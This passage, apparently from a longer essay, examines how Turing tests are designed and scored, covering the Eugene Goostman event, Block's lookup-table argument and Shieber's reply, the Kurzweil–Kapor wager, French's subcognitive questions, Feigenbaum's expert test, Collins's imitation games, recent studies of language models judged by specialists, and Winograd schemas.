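The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried such questions on the program after the event and reported its answers in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*. He asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, and it said it couldn't make a choice right now. He asked how many legs a camel has, and later how many an ant has, and both times it replied, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, object when people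 who already know they are talking to a program declare that it is obviously one. Their objection to the verdict is fair, since Aaronson knew what he was talking to. But a judge at the Royal Society could also have asked about the shoebox, and a persona of any age or nationality would not excuse the program's answer.

Five minutes was enough for some judges to identify a program. Bennie Mols, a science writer who took part, describes in Communications of the ACM how he exposed one by asking for personal opinions and memories, which he knew chatbots handled poorly. When he asked about the situation in Ukraine, the program said it would get back to him tomorrow, and it later mentioned "my makers". A long answer that appeared almost at once confirmed his suspicion.

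The human witnesses gave the judges less help than they might have. In Turing's parlour game the woman tries to help the judge, but Warwick and Shah asked the witnesses only to be themselves and not to reveal who they were. When one judge asked a witness "are you a computer?", the witness replied "What do you think?" Another witness, when asked for a name, typed "i dont kno". The judge thought that witness was a machine and the program JFred was a man, probably an American.

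### Whether 30% is a pass mark

Warwick and Shah treat Turing's 1950 forecast as a rule that a machine passes if judges fail to identify it at least 30% of the time in five-minute tests. Eugene needed to fool nine or ten of 30 judges, depending on whether exactly 30% is enough. It fooled ten, and Elbot fooled eight.

Shieber objected that Turing meant his 1950 forecast as a prediction of progress, not as the standard for passing. In his view, a machine passes when judges do no better than chance at telling it from a human in a long and wide-ranging conversation, whereas judges identified Eugene as a machine about two times in three. He added that DOCTOR had arguably fulfilled the forecast decades earlier. HuffPost UK's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* also separates the forecast from the test, which Turing expected machines to take much longer to pass.

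The scoring rule that Copeland finds in the 1950 paper has no fixed percentage. To apply it, the organisers would also have had to run the man-and-woman game and use the man's success rate as the pass mark.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues in *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* that a machine would need a lifelong ability to converse that nobody could tell from a real pen-pal's. The title refers to Turing's remark that it would be absurd to settle whether machines can think by a statistical survey. But Turing was talking about asking people what they mean by "think", so his remark doesn't rule out scoring the test by the percentage of judges a machine fools.

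In their reply, Warwick and Shah concede that Turing's sentence reads "more in the sense of a prediction". They defend the figures as the only ones he gave, and say they want to run the test he described, not a better one devised by somebody else. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in the rules, but the figures are still a forecast, and Turing never set a pass mark. Warwick and Shah also acknowledge that he may have meant five minutes with each hidden party, which would double the length of the game.

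They also say that programs of the time were not ready for longer conversations, and that fooling a judge for twenty minutes would be extremely difficult. The first Loebner committee had restricted topics for the same reason. If a program would no longer fool the judge after another fifteen minutes of conversation, it is hard to see how its five-minute result is evidence of thinking.

Warwick and Shah mainly argue that a pass means very little. They quote Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, who said that "of course" nobody had passed the test, because human-level AI was still a very long way off. They answer that the test was never a test of human-level intelligence, so a machine can pass without having it. Shanahan's inference assumes that the test works, which is itself disputed. But with their reply, Warwick and Shah also give up most of what made the announcement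 interesting. In their other paper, they had suggested that one can argue from Eugene's score that it thinks, while admitting that five minutes is a short time on which to base that claim.

They point out that a machine could pass by saying nothing, which shows how little a pass need mean. A judge who receives no replies will often answer "unsure", and their rule counts this as a success for the machine. At the Royal Society, Cleverbot sent one judge six blank replies, apparently because of a technical fault, and the judge was unsure what it was. This resembled Weizenbaum's joke about the electric typewriter. Cleverbot's final score was 7%, or two judges out of 30, so at least half of its success came from silence. The fault lies as much with the scoring as with Turing's test. If the organisers had counted only verdicts of "human", Cleverbot would have earned nothing from that judge, and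 Eugene would have scored 20%.

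## How long a test must be: Block's lookup table and the Kurzweil–Kapor wager

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that in principle no Turing test is long enough, because a machine could pass a test of any fixed length by looking up its replies.

Block wanted to refute a definition of intelligence, and he began by making the definition as strong as he could. Human judges are its weak point, since a program like DOCTOR can fool them, and they may also reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style. So Block left the judge out. On the definition he considered, a thing is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". That includes remarks no judge ever thought of making. His argument that even this isn't enough runs roughly as follows:

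1. Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous.
2. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on.
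4. The machine therefore has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, so it meets the definition.
5. But all it does is search a list. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The ability to converse sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence. It also matters how the machine arrives at its replies.

Block compares the lookup machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Both grandmasters face brilliant play, but the games are no evidence that the man is clever. Block would credit a machine with what it achieved using general methods for learning and solving problems, even if its makers had supplied those methods. He credits the lookup machine's puns to its makers because they thought of every one.

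Block said only that the machine lacks "richness" of information processing, which is vague, as Rapaport points out in his review of Shieber's anthology. Rapaport adds that looking things up in a table is arguably a computation, and so perhaps a kind of cognition. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, locates the machine's failing in its use of language rather than its inner workings. The machine's behaviour differs from a person's in one obvious way, since it cannot continue the conversation after its hour is up.

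Block argued that the programmers need only prepare for a human lifetime, even if the length of the test is chosen at random so that they can't know it in advance. Few people could pass a test that lasted ninety years, and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred.

This shows that intelligence cannot consist in passing a test, but it doesn't show that anyone could build the machine. By Block's figures, there may be 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful English sentences of twenty words, and an hour's test might contain 100 of them. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. That is a fair point about definitions, but someone who has just watched a machine pass wants to know whether that machine is intelligent, and can reasonably assume that it doesn't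 store that many conversations.

### Limiting the size of the table

Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls memorisation the best argument against a behavioural test. He had already answered it in his 2007 paper on interactive proofs, where he accepts Block's point about logic but adds the condition that the machine must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

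Dennett had urged this condition on Block in 1978. Block objected that anyone who adopts it no longer judges by behaviour alone, because the condition concerns what is inside the machine. Shieber replies that a long enough test can itself show that a machine meets the condition, provided the universe can hold only a limited amount of information.

To show how a judge can generalize from some conversations to all possible ones, Shieber imagines throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch of unknown size. If 75 out of 100 darts land in the red, the patch very probably covers more than half the board. Likewise, if a machine can cope with at most half of all possible conversations, the chance that it copes with more than three quarters of *k* conversations chosen at random is less than *e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup>. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>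 for 1,000.

A machine that passes enough random tests can therefore very probably handle a large share of all possible conversations. If it does this by memory, it has to store a reply for each of them. Shieber works out when that becomes physically impossible:

1. He assumes that nothing smaller than about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres across can store a bit, the smallest unit of information. The part of the universe that could affect any one place then holds at most 10<sup>184</sup> bits, which he rounds up to 10<sup>200</sup>.
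2. English text carries about one bit per character, so each further character roughly doubles the number of things a judge may have said.
3. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, the number of possibilities has reached 10<sup>200</sup>, and no table in the universe could cover them.
4. At a normal speaking rate of 200 words a minute, this takes less than a minute.

Other physical estimates put the limit at 10<sup>120</sup> or even 10<sup>90</sup> bits, in which case a conversation of about 400 or 300 characters would be enough. Block suggested that his machine might fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible, but Shieber answers that the limit of 10<sup>120</sup> holds however finely matter can be divided. Even if the first estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, 4,000 characters would be enough.

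Shieber's estimate of "less than a minute" is a little low for a typed test. A judge who types 200 characters a minute needs more than three minutes to produce 670 characters and twenty minutes to produce 4,000.

A table that somebody could build would run out much sooner. Suppose it has 10<sup>21</sup> entries, which would fill a billion one-terabyte drives even at one byte per entry. Seventy characters allow 2<sup>70</sup> messages, or about 10<sup>21</sup>, so the judge exhausts the table after typing for 21 seconds. In five minutes the judge types 1,000 characters, which allow 2<sup>1000</sup> messages, or about 10<sup>301</sup>.

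Restricting the topic would not make the table small enough to store. Even if keeping to one subject halved the information in each character, five minutes would still allow about 10<sup>150</sup> inputs. So any program, whether a chatbot or a language model, that runs on a real computer and can handle most five-minute conversations is not looking up whole conversations in a table.

Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection and allows that another argument against the test may succeed. Even if a machine has not memorised its replies, we still have to ask how it produces them. Block also imagined a robot whose computer works out a particular person's replies from a theory of that person's psychology. The robot might not need a lookup table that explodes in size, but Block suggested that it still might not be thinking. In 2002 Block told Shieber that his own suggestion had gone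 too far.

### Judges who ask the usual things

Eugene Goostman is a better example of what can go wrong in practice. The judges it fooled sent it about six messages each. If each message had thirty characters, they could have typed some 10<sup>54</sup> different things. Eugene obviously did not contain a reply to each, yet it fooled these judges without understanding much.

Shieber's argument requires the judges' questions to be a random sample from the whole range of possible conversation. Real judges mostly make the same small talk, and doing well at that is little evidence that a program can handle other subjects. A topic rule has the same effect, except that it forbids judges to ask about anything else. Shieber makes a similar point about the "cooked demo", in which someone asks a program only what it can handle and onlookers are impressed.

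Predictable questions also allow a much smaller program. Suppose the judge sends one of twenty familiar messages at each turn. Six turns then allow 20<sup>6</sup>, or 64 million, conversations, and Block's machine needs an entry for every one because its replies depend on everything said so far. A program that ignores the earlier messages needs only twenty replies, or 120 if it must never repeat itself. Templates such as HeX's reduce the work further, since one template works for any made-up word.

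A program of this kind fails when the right answer depends on what came before. After the Royal Society event, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil chatted with Eugene, knowing that it was a program. Kurzweil mentioned that he lived in the capital of the United States, but Eugene later told him twice that he still hadn't said where he lived. When he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he put in two and then two more, Eugene replied that it had forgotten the exact number. It gave almost the same reply to a different question about marbles at the end of the chat.

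Block had foreseen programs like this. People misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only has to do as well as a person doesn't need a perfect table. It might need only "a relatively small number of trees plus a bag of tricks" like those in DOCTOR. A tree is a set of prepared conversations that branches with each thing the judge may say. He thought the combinatorial explosion would still come eventually, but perhaps only after the machine had talked for as long as anyone required.

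More time therefore helps mainly because it lets judges get past the usual questions and refer back to earlier answers. The number of minutes is only a rough measure of this, because judges learn nothing while they wait for replies. Shieber reports in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist who judged at the Royal Society, complained of long delays before replies.

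### The two-hour wager

The longest Turing test that anyone has specified in detail comes from a 2002 bet between Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules, which the two men spent months negotiating.

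A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people who represent their views, take two seats and together choose a neutral third member. The committee appoints three judges and three human witnesses. Each judge chats by text for two hours with the computer and two hours with each witness, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A full session has at least three trials, or at least 72 hours of conversation.

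At the end of a trial, each judge says whether each of the four hidden parties is human or machine, and also ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer must do both of the following:

- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- Its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three witnesses.

Suppose the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 4, for a median of 3. If the witnesses' medians are 4, 2 and 1, the computer has beaten two of them and meets the second condition.

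Kapor thought no machine would manage this by 2029. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), he stressed that judges could ask about anything in human experience and connect one subject with another. He argued that people have bodies, feelings and surroundings, and that they learn mostly by living. Much of what they know is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down, so a machine could not learn it by reading and would be unable to fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it".

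In his *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”* (2002), Kurzweil called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would have real or virtual bodies and would learn by dealing with people and watching them interact online. He also observed that a machine has no human past and must invent one. Since an invented life is harder to defend than a real one, the machine would have to be more intelligent than a person to pass as human.

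Kurzweil's last point holds only if the interview is long and searching. Eugene also had an invented life, but it made the program's task easier because nobody had time to examine it.

Kapor was too pessimistic about how far a machine could get by reading. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reports that two language models convinced people that they were human. But the wager asks for more than that, and most of its rules deal with some trick or accident that had affected earlier tests:

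| Rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Two hours with each hidden party | A program that fills the time with small talk and a few prepared stories |
| No limits on subject | A program that can discuss only the topic its makers chose |
| A verdict of human or machine on everyone | Counting "unsure" as a success, as at the Royal Society |
| A ranking against three witnesses | A lenient judge who calls everybody human |
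| Witnesses try to seem as human as possible | Evasive witnesses who make the machine look good |
| No human being or living neurons in the computer | A hidden person who supplies the answers |
| No machine assistance for the people taking part | Witnesses who let a computer write their replies |

A further rule protects the machine by barring judges who know the witnesses, personally or by reputation. A judge who recognised a friend could confirm the friend's identity with a shared memory. After identifying all three witnesses this way, the judge would know which party was the computer without having learned anything about it.

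### Later statements and forecasts

When the University of Reading announced Eugene's success in 2014, people from around the world congratulated Kurzweil on winning the bet, but he declined to claim it. He called Eugene's persona "effectively a restriction" and said that naive judges are easy to fool in five minutes. Years earlier, he had predicted that people would announce a pass prematurely and that knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, would debunk the claims.

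Long Now's *How hard should the Turing test be* contrasts Eugene's five-minute test with the two hours in the wager, and notes that anyone who adjusts the rules implicitly sets a standard for human intelligence.

In about 2022 Kurzweil said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a valid test "goes for hours, not just a few minutes", and that the judge should be fairly sophisticated about what computers can and can't do. This requirement for the judge is stricter than the written rules, and it departs from Turing, who did not want judges who were experts on machines. In September 2026 the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported that Kurzweil still stood by his old forecast for about 2029.

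Forecasters mostly expect Kurzweil to win. Matthew Barnett put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). By October 2025, 525 people had made forecasts, and their combined estimate was 85%. These forecasts predate the models of 2026. They also depend on more than the ability of machines, because someone has to organise the test, and anyone who calls for one before the final session in 2029 has to arrange the funding.

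A related question on the site is when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test". "Informed" means that the participants know about AI, and "adversarial" means that the judges are trying to expose the machine. The wager's rules leave both conditions to the committee. In September 2025 the median date on Metaculus was April 2029, from 174 forecasters. A month later it was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. *AGI When*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, refers to both Barnett's criteria and the wager for what it calls a high-quality test. So forecasters have at least begun to treat a two-hour test with a determined judge as the standard.

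### What a machine could still exploit

The wager's rules expressly allow fictional histories, so a machine could still play a child, a foreigner or, to use Block's example, a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. Such a role would be much harder to sustain for two hours than for five minutes, and the machine would rank lower if the human witnesses seemed more natural. But the role would still excuse ignorance for the whole two hours. The committee could forbid such roles, since it writes the detailed procedures and its main duty is to prevent cheating.

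The choice of witnesses also matters. The computer needs to match only two of the three, so two dull or confused witnesses could let it pass, as one confused witness helped Suzette in the 2010 Loebner contest. The rules also don't require judges to have any particular knowledge. Kapor's argument assumes a smart and hostile judge, and he would have to use his seat on the committee to get one.

Shieber describes a trick that would fool even excellent judges. If two judges interview the computer at the same time, a six-line program can send each judge's messages to the other. Each judge would then be talking to a real person, though they might wonder why that person asked so many questions. The committee can prevent this by letting only one judge at a time talk to the computer.

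A more serious gap is that the rules require at least three trials but don't say how to combine them. With only three judges in each, luck plays a large part. Imagine a machine so good that the judges rank the four parties at random and call only the lowest one a machine. Its median rank is 3 or 4 half the time, which is always enough to pass, and a median of 2 is enough in another sixteenth of cases. So it passes a single trial about 56% of the time. Its chance of passing the session then depends heavily on the missing rule:

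| Trials it must pass | Chance for a machine nobody can detect |
|---|---|
| At least one of three | 92% |
| At least two of three | 59% |
| All three | 18% |

The strictest rule would usually fail a machine that nobody could tell from a person, while the most lenient would give a detectable machine three chances to pass by luck. Kurzweil can also ask for sessions before 2029, although the foundation need not hold more than two. More judges would reduce the effect of luck in either direction, but each would add eight hours of interviews.

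Even with a fair way of combining the trials, judges could still waste their time. In two hours, a judge who types for half the time produces about 12,000 characters, enough for some 10<sup>3600</sup> different inputs, far more than any table could cover. But a judge who spends the two hours on holidays, films and the weather will use very few of those possibilities. A long interview gives judges time to ask a revealing question, but doesn't ensure that they will think of one.

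## Limiting the questions on purpose: French, Feigenbaum, Collins and Winograd schemas

The psychologist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that a judge free to ask anything could expose any machine that had not lived a human life, however intelligent it was. He agreed with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent. But he thought we could not learn much about intelligence in general from the test, because only a machine with human experience could pass.

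He illustrates this with an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot define flight, so they agree to count as flying anything they cannot tell from a seagull on a radar screen. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail this test, but so do helicopters, bats and hummingbirds, and perhaps seagulls from other islands. French worried that the Turing test would likewise fail a good program, whereas the usual complaint about the Loebner contests was that bad programs did too well.

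### Flugblogs and dry leaves

French's judge prepares for the test by questioning a group of people from the same culture as the human witness. In his first example, the judge times how quickly they decide whether strings of letters are words. People recognise "butter" faster just after seeing "bread" than after an unrelated word such as "dog". The next day the judge gives both hidden parties the same task and decides that the one whose times are closer to the group's averages is the human. French thought a machine would fail because the strength of such associations depends on experience. Someone who has baked cakes, for instance, associates breaking eggs with putting something in the oven.

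French calls these questions subcognitive because their answers reveal unconscious mental processes. A critic might object that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence and should be excluded, so French replaces them with a rating game that needs only conversation. The judge asks, for example, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, on a scale from 0 to 10. French suggests that it sounds awful because it calls up words like "ugly", "thug" and "blob". "Flugly" has the same first syllable, but it makes a rather sweet name for a teddy bear because it also suggests "snugly" and "cuddly". It would not suit a glamorous film star. A machine cannot look these words up because French invented them.

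If the critic bans invented words too, the judge can ask the hidden parties to "rate dry leaves as hiding places". No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in piles of them, but most people think of it immediately, and French would rate the leaves about 4. He would rate radios 3 or 4 as musical instruments. His list also includes grand pianos as wheelbarrows and banana splits as medicine.

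French then argues that no rule could exclude such questions and leave a useful test:

1. Intelligence has a lot to do with sorting things into categories and seeing analogies, so a test of intelligence must ask about these.
2. Categories have vague edges, and people judge the doubtful cases by associations they have picked up over a lifetime. Shoes are not food, but they might be to someone who has not eaten for ten days.
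3. Questions about categories and analogies are therefore subcognitive, even when they look like ordinary questions.
4. A rule that removed them would leave questions like "What is the capital of France?", which test very little.

Limiting the questions this way would also rule out Turing's own questions about comparing a person to a summer's or a winter's day. Hiding the machine's body does not solve the problem either. French imagines a being just like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would have different associations with crawling, long trousers and crowded corridors, and a judge could discover this through text alone. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he again called even the standard test "too hard and too anthropocentric".

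French is probably right that no rule can cleanly separate the two kinds of question. But his judge can identify the machine largely because of the survey. If one hidden party rates dry leaves 4 and the other rates them 6, a judge who has not polled anyone learns almost nothing. To reach a reliable verdict from such small differences, the judge needs to compare fifty or a hundred ratings with a group's averages. Organisers could forbid surveys without deciding which questions are subcognitive.

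French's scoring of the game also has a flaw. Suppose, with invented figures, that people rate radios at 3.5 on average and that a typical person's rating is 1.5 points from that average. A machine whose rating is only half a point away will look more human than most people. Choosing whoever is closer to the average rewards a machine that has learned what people think on average, whether or not it has had the experiences behind their ratings, such as hiding in a pile of leaves.

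### Associations learned from text

In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied that a computer without a body can learn these associations from text. His program searched about 350 million web pages and counted how often words occurred near each other. French answered that the program failed on even simple questions because it ignored context and the relations between words. For example, the number of pages that mention both pianos and wheelbarrows is the same whether the judge asks about pianos as wheelbarrows or wheelbarrows as pianos. French added that a clever judge would unmask the machine even if it could answer many of the questions.

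Language models learn from far more text and also consider context, so they are a better test of Turney's idea. Their associations still differ from people's. *The truth is no diaper* (2025) compares three models with Slovene speakers who said what emotional words reminded them of. For "dangerous", the models' answers included "risky" and "hazardous", while people's included "man" and "dog". *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024) cites a similar finding by Digutsch and Kosinski that overlap in meaning predicts associations better in GPT-3 than in humans.

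This gives French some support, but the prompt in the Slovene comparison did not ask the models to imitate anybody. A model trying to pass could give the answer it expects from a person, even if it would otherwise answer differently. Researchers have also used language models to generate the word-recognition times in French's first example, according to the references in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025). A machine that can predict how long people take could wait that long before replying. So French may have been right that the test measures likeness to humans, but wrong that a machine must live like a human to achieve it.

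### Feigenbaum's test of one profession

Edward Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, shared French's worry that the test demands too much at once, but he thought restriction could help. Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, had built some of the first expert systems, programs that apply a large store of knowledge to one specialised task. Turing's judge has to combine many abilities into a single verdict. A machine that was as good as Einstein at physics but poor at everyday language would fail. Feigenbaum therefore proposed to test depth of reasoning and leave out breadth:

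1. The organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology.
2. In each field, a member of the US National Academies competes with the machine.
3. Another member from the same field is the judge and doesn't know which party is which. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague.
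4. The judge tries to pick out the colleague. The game can be repeated with different pairs of members.
5. The machine meets the challenge if the judges in at least one of the three fields cannot reliably tell it from the expert.

To keep skill with ordinary language out of the result, the organisers can also require both parties to use the field's own technical jargon.

Feigenbaum's test avoids much of what went wrong with PARRY, where the psychiatrists either did not know they were talking to a program or only read transcripts. Feigenbaum's judge knows the subject, knows that one party is a machine and asks the questions. The machine also has little excuse for evasion, because an astrophysicist who changes the subject when a colleague asks for a calculation seems incompetent. It is hard to think of a trick that solves an unfamiliar problem in astrophysics without doing any astrophysics,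 so Shieber's objection that tests within reach of current technology reward tricks seems weaker here.

*Artificial Intelligence in Humans* (2013) objects that someone trained to answer questions like an expert might be hard to tell from a real one, much as some students do well in exams through memory and technique. The objection is good against a judge who asks standard questions, but weaker against one who invents problems and follows up on the answers, as the eminent judges Feigenbaum chose should be able to do.

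The pass mark is more of a problem. Suppose there are ten rounds in each field, and we call the judges reliable only if guessing would match their score no more than 5% of the time. They must then be right in at least nine of the ten rounds. A machine that they can spot 80% of the time would pass in about 62% of fields, and would pass in at least one field out of three about 95% of the time. With so few rounds, the organisers could announce success for a machine that judges can usually identify.

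A convincing pass would show only that the machine can reason about one field as well as a leading expert, at least in words. Feigenbaum was content to call such a machine partially intelligent. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the judge is looking for a human and the machine could fail by surpassing the expert. Feigenbaum noted that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to tell from the expert because it would offer theories no human had reached.

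*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) revives part of the proposal for language models, with longer conversations, expert judges and human witnesses who might be, for example, expert programmers. Unlike Feigenbaum, it would also include practical tasks such as building websites, and it aims to measure general intelligence.

### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

The sociologist Harry Collins took the machine's place in something close to Feigenbaum's game, played with a group of physicists. He had studied the search for gravitational waves since 1972 and spent years at physicists' conferences and dinners, but he could not do the calculations or help to build the detectors. He claimed to have interactional expertise, which Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes as fluency in a group's language without the ability to take a full part in its activities. Collins,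 Evans and colleagues (2006) suggest in *Experiments with interactional expertise* that specialist journalists and reviewers of scientific papers rely on the same ability.

In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes testing this on himself. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine other physicists from the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was by Collins, and had to say which. Seven said they could not tell, and the other two wrongly chose Collins as the physicist.

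Nature reported the result under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins objects to calling it a hoax and describes it as "a demonstration of genuine understanding". Which description is fairer depends on what the judges were supposed to detect. If it was the ability to do physics, the test failed, because Collins had no such ability. Orzel (2006), in *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro*, describes the questions as qualitative, and one request for a calculation would probably have exposed him. But if the judges were supposed to detect whether he could reason about physics in words, the result may well have been correct.

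A second test supports Collins's interpretation. In 2015 he was less involved in the field and wanted to know how much he had forgotten. He and eight other people answered eight new questions. One of them asked what problems physicists could avoid by building a detector underground. The markers did not see who had written each answer, and gave it from 1 to 4 points, so the maximum was 32. The table gives average totals from two groups of markers:

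| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |

If Collins had merely sounded like a scientist, the astronomers and astrophysicists should have done at least as well as he did. They were trained in physics and had heard talks by their colleagues, yet the specialists gave them scores close to the social scientists'. The specialists could also plainly spot poor answers, which the 2006 test had not established, while the social scientists who marked the answers could barely tell anyone apart. This contrast supports Feigenbaum's choice of judges, though the evidence can't be strong with so few people. However, one physicist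 from outside the field gave Collins much lower marks than the specialists did (19 against 25), and Collins wonders whether style was the reason.

Collins also got the underground question partly wrong. He thought the main benefit of being underground was protection from the gravitational effects of shifting air. Physicists had accepted this view about ten years earlier, but had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. At first he marked the physicists' answers down because he was sure they were mistaken. His understanding dated from when he last talked to physicists regularly.

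Collins and his colleagues have played the game with other groups. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Collins explains that blind people live among the sighted and hear them talk all the time, whereas few sighted people spend much time among the blind. The result shows that ordinary judges can catch an impostor who has not had the relevant conversations.

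It also counts against French's view that associations formed by a different body would always show. Collins argues that a community needs people with the right bodies to develop its language, but an individual can learn the language by talking to them. People had to play tennis to invent its language, but someone who has never played can learn it from those who do. Collins admits that this takes a long time, and his claim is about people who talk with a community for years. A machine that has only read what the community wrote might not learn as much.

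### Language models judged by specialists

In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) let rock climbers ask anything they thought would distinguish ChatGPT-4 from another climber. The model passed in several areas of conversation but was unconvincing about bodily experience. Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report in *Cultural Competence in Context* that it was fluent in climbing slang and facts but not in talking about fear or the discipline of training. These findings are roughly what French would have predicted, though they come from only a pilot study.

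Segersven and Henttonen then held a broader test in Finnish with a later model, ChatGPT 5.2, expecting judges to catch it. Each judge questioned the model and a Finnish person, with no time limit. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Questions about the senses and physical surroundings gave the judges no advantage on average, although they used this approach only 14 times. Slang misled the judges, who took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges and reached the right verdict in only two of them. So a judge who knows a culture well can still be fooled by not knowing what machines can do. The researchers also helped the model by telling it how long the person's answer was and asking it to match that length.

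In medicine, doctors recognised the answers of a model that had no such help. Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, asked cancer doctors in European hospitals to write down questions from their radiotherapy work. Three specialists with at least ten years' experience each answered 50 of these, and so did Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a language model adapted to medicine. Doctors who did not know the source rated each answer and judged whether a person or an AI had written it.

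They correctly identified the source of 78% of the specialists' answers and 72% of the model's, so they could tell the two apart fairly well. But they rated the quality of the model's answers 3.38 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.63 for the specialists', and judged 16% of the model's answers potentially harmful, compared with 13% of the specialists'. Neither difference was statistically significant, although one of the three specialists did significantly better than the model.

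The model failed to imitate the experts, though its medical advice was not much worse than theirs. Length may partly explain the failure, since its answers were typically about twice as long. The researchers had told it to be brief and correct but had not asked it to seem human. Feigenbaum wanted his test to measure the quality of reasoning. In this study the ratings did that, while the guesses about who wrote each answer seem to have measured something else.

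Recognising machine-written text may not require knowledge of the field. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* reports that experts in medicine and in the humanities could both recognise ChatGPT's essays on medical subjects, largely by their style. Specialists have done worse with other kinds of text. In *The detectability paradox*, medical experts distinguished machine-written reports from human ones with about 60% accuracy, and the figure for hospital discharge notes in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* was 51.7%. None of these readers could question the author, so they had little chance to use what they knew. Feigenbaum's version, in which an expert sets problems and follows them up, is a much harder test.

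### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, went further than Feigenbaum and removed both the conversation and the judge. In his Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2010, a program answers fixed questions with two possible answers each. He thought the Loebner contests and the fuss over Eugene Goostman showed how easily a program could get by through evading questions. In his test, a program can't joke, change the subject or claim to be thirteen as Goostman did.

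Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell its history. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the authors, had helped Levesque develop it. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, and the change alters what a pronoun refers to. Levesque took the name from Terry Winograd, who had published such a pair in 1972. The best-known example works like this:

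1. The program reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and must say whether the trophy or the suitcase is too large.
2. People know that a thing won't fit into a container if the thing is too big, so they answer "the trophy".
3. If we change "large" to "small", the answer becomes "the suitcase", because a container can also be too small.
4. A program that always chooses the nearest noun answers "the suitcase" both times and is right once. The same goes for any rule that ignores the changed word.
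5. The organisers pick one sentence of each pair at random, so such a program scores 50% on average, as it would by guessing.

Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by word association. This excluded a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. And the sentences had to be so natural that a reader would hardly notice the ambiguity.

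If a schema meets this last condition, readers work out the pronoun without noticing, so the question is subcognitive by French's definition. Some schemas also depend on culture. In one, Bob has paid for Charlie's college education, Charlie acts as though it never happened, and the reader must decide which of them is hurt or which is ungrateful. Kocijan and colleagues remark that this might not work where college is nearly free. Levesque's format therefore prevents evasion but still tests human experience along with intelligence.

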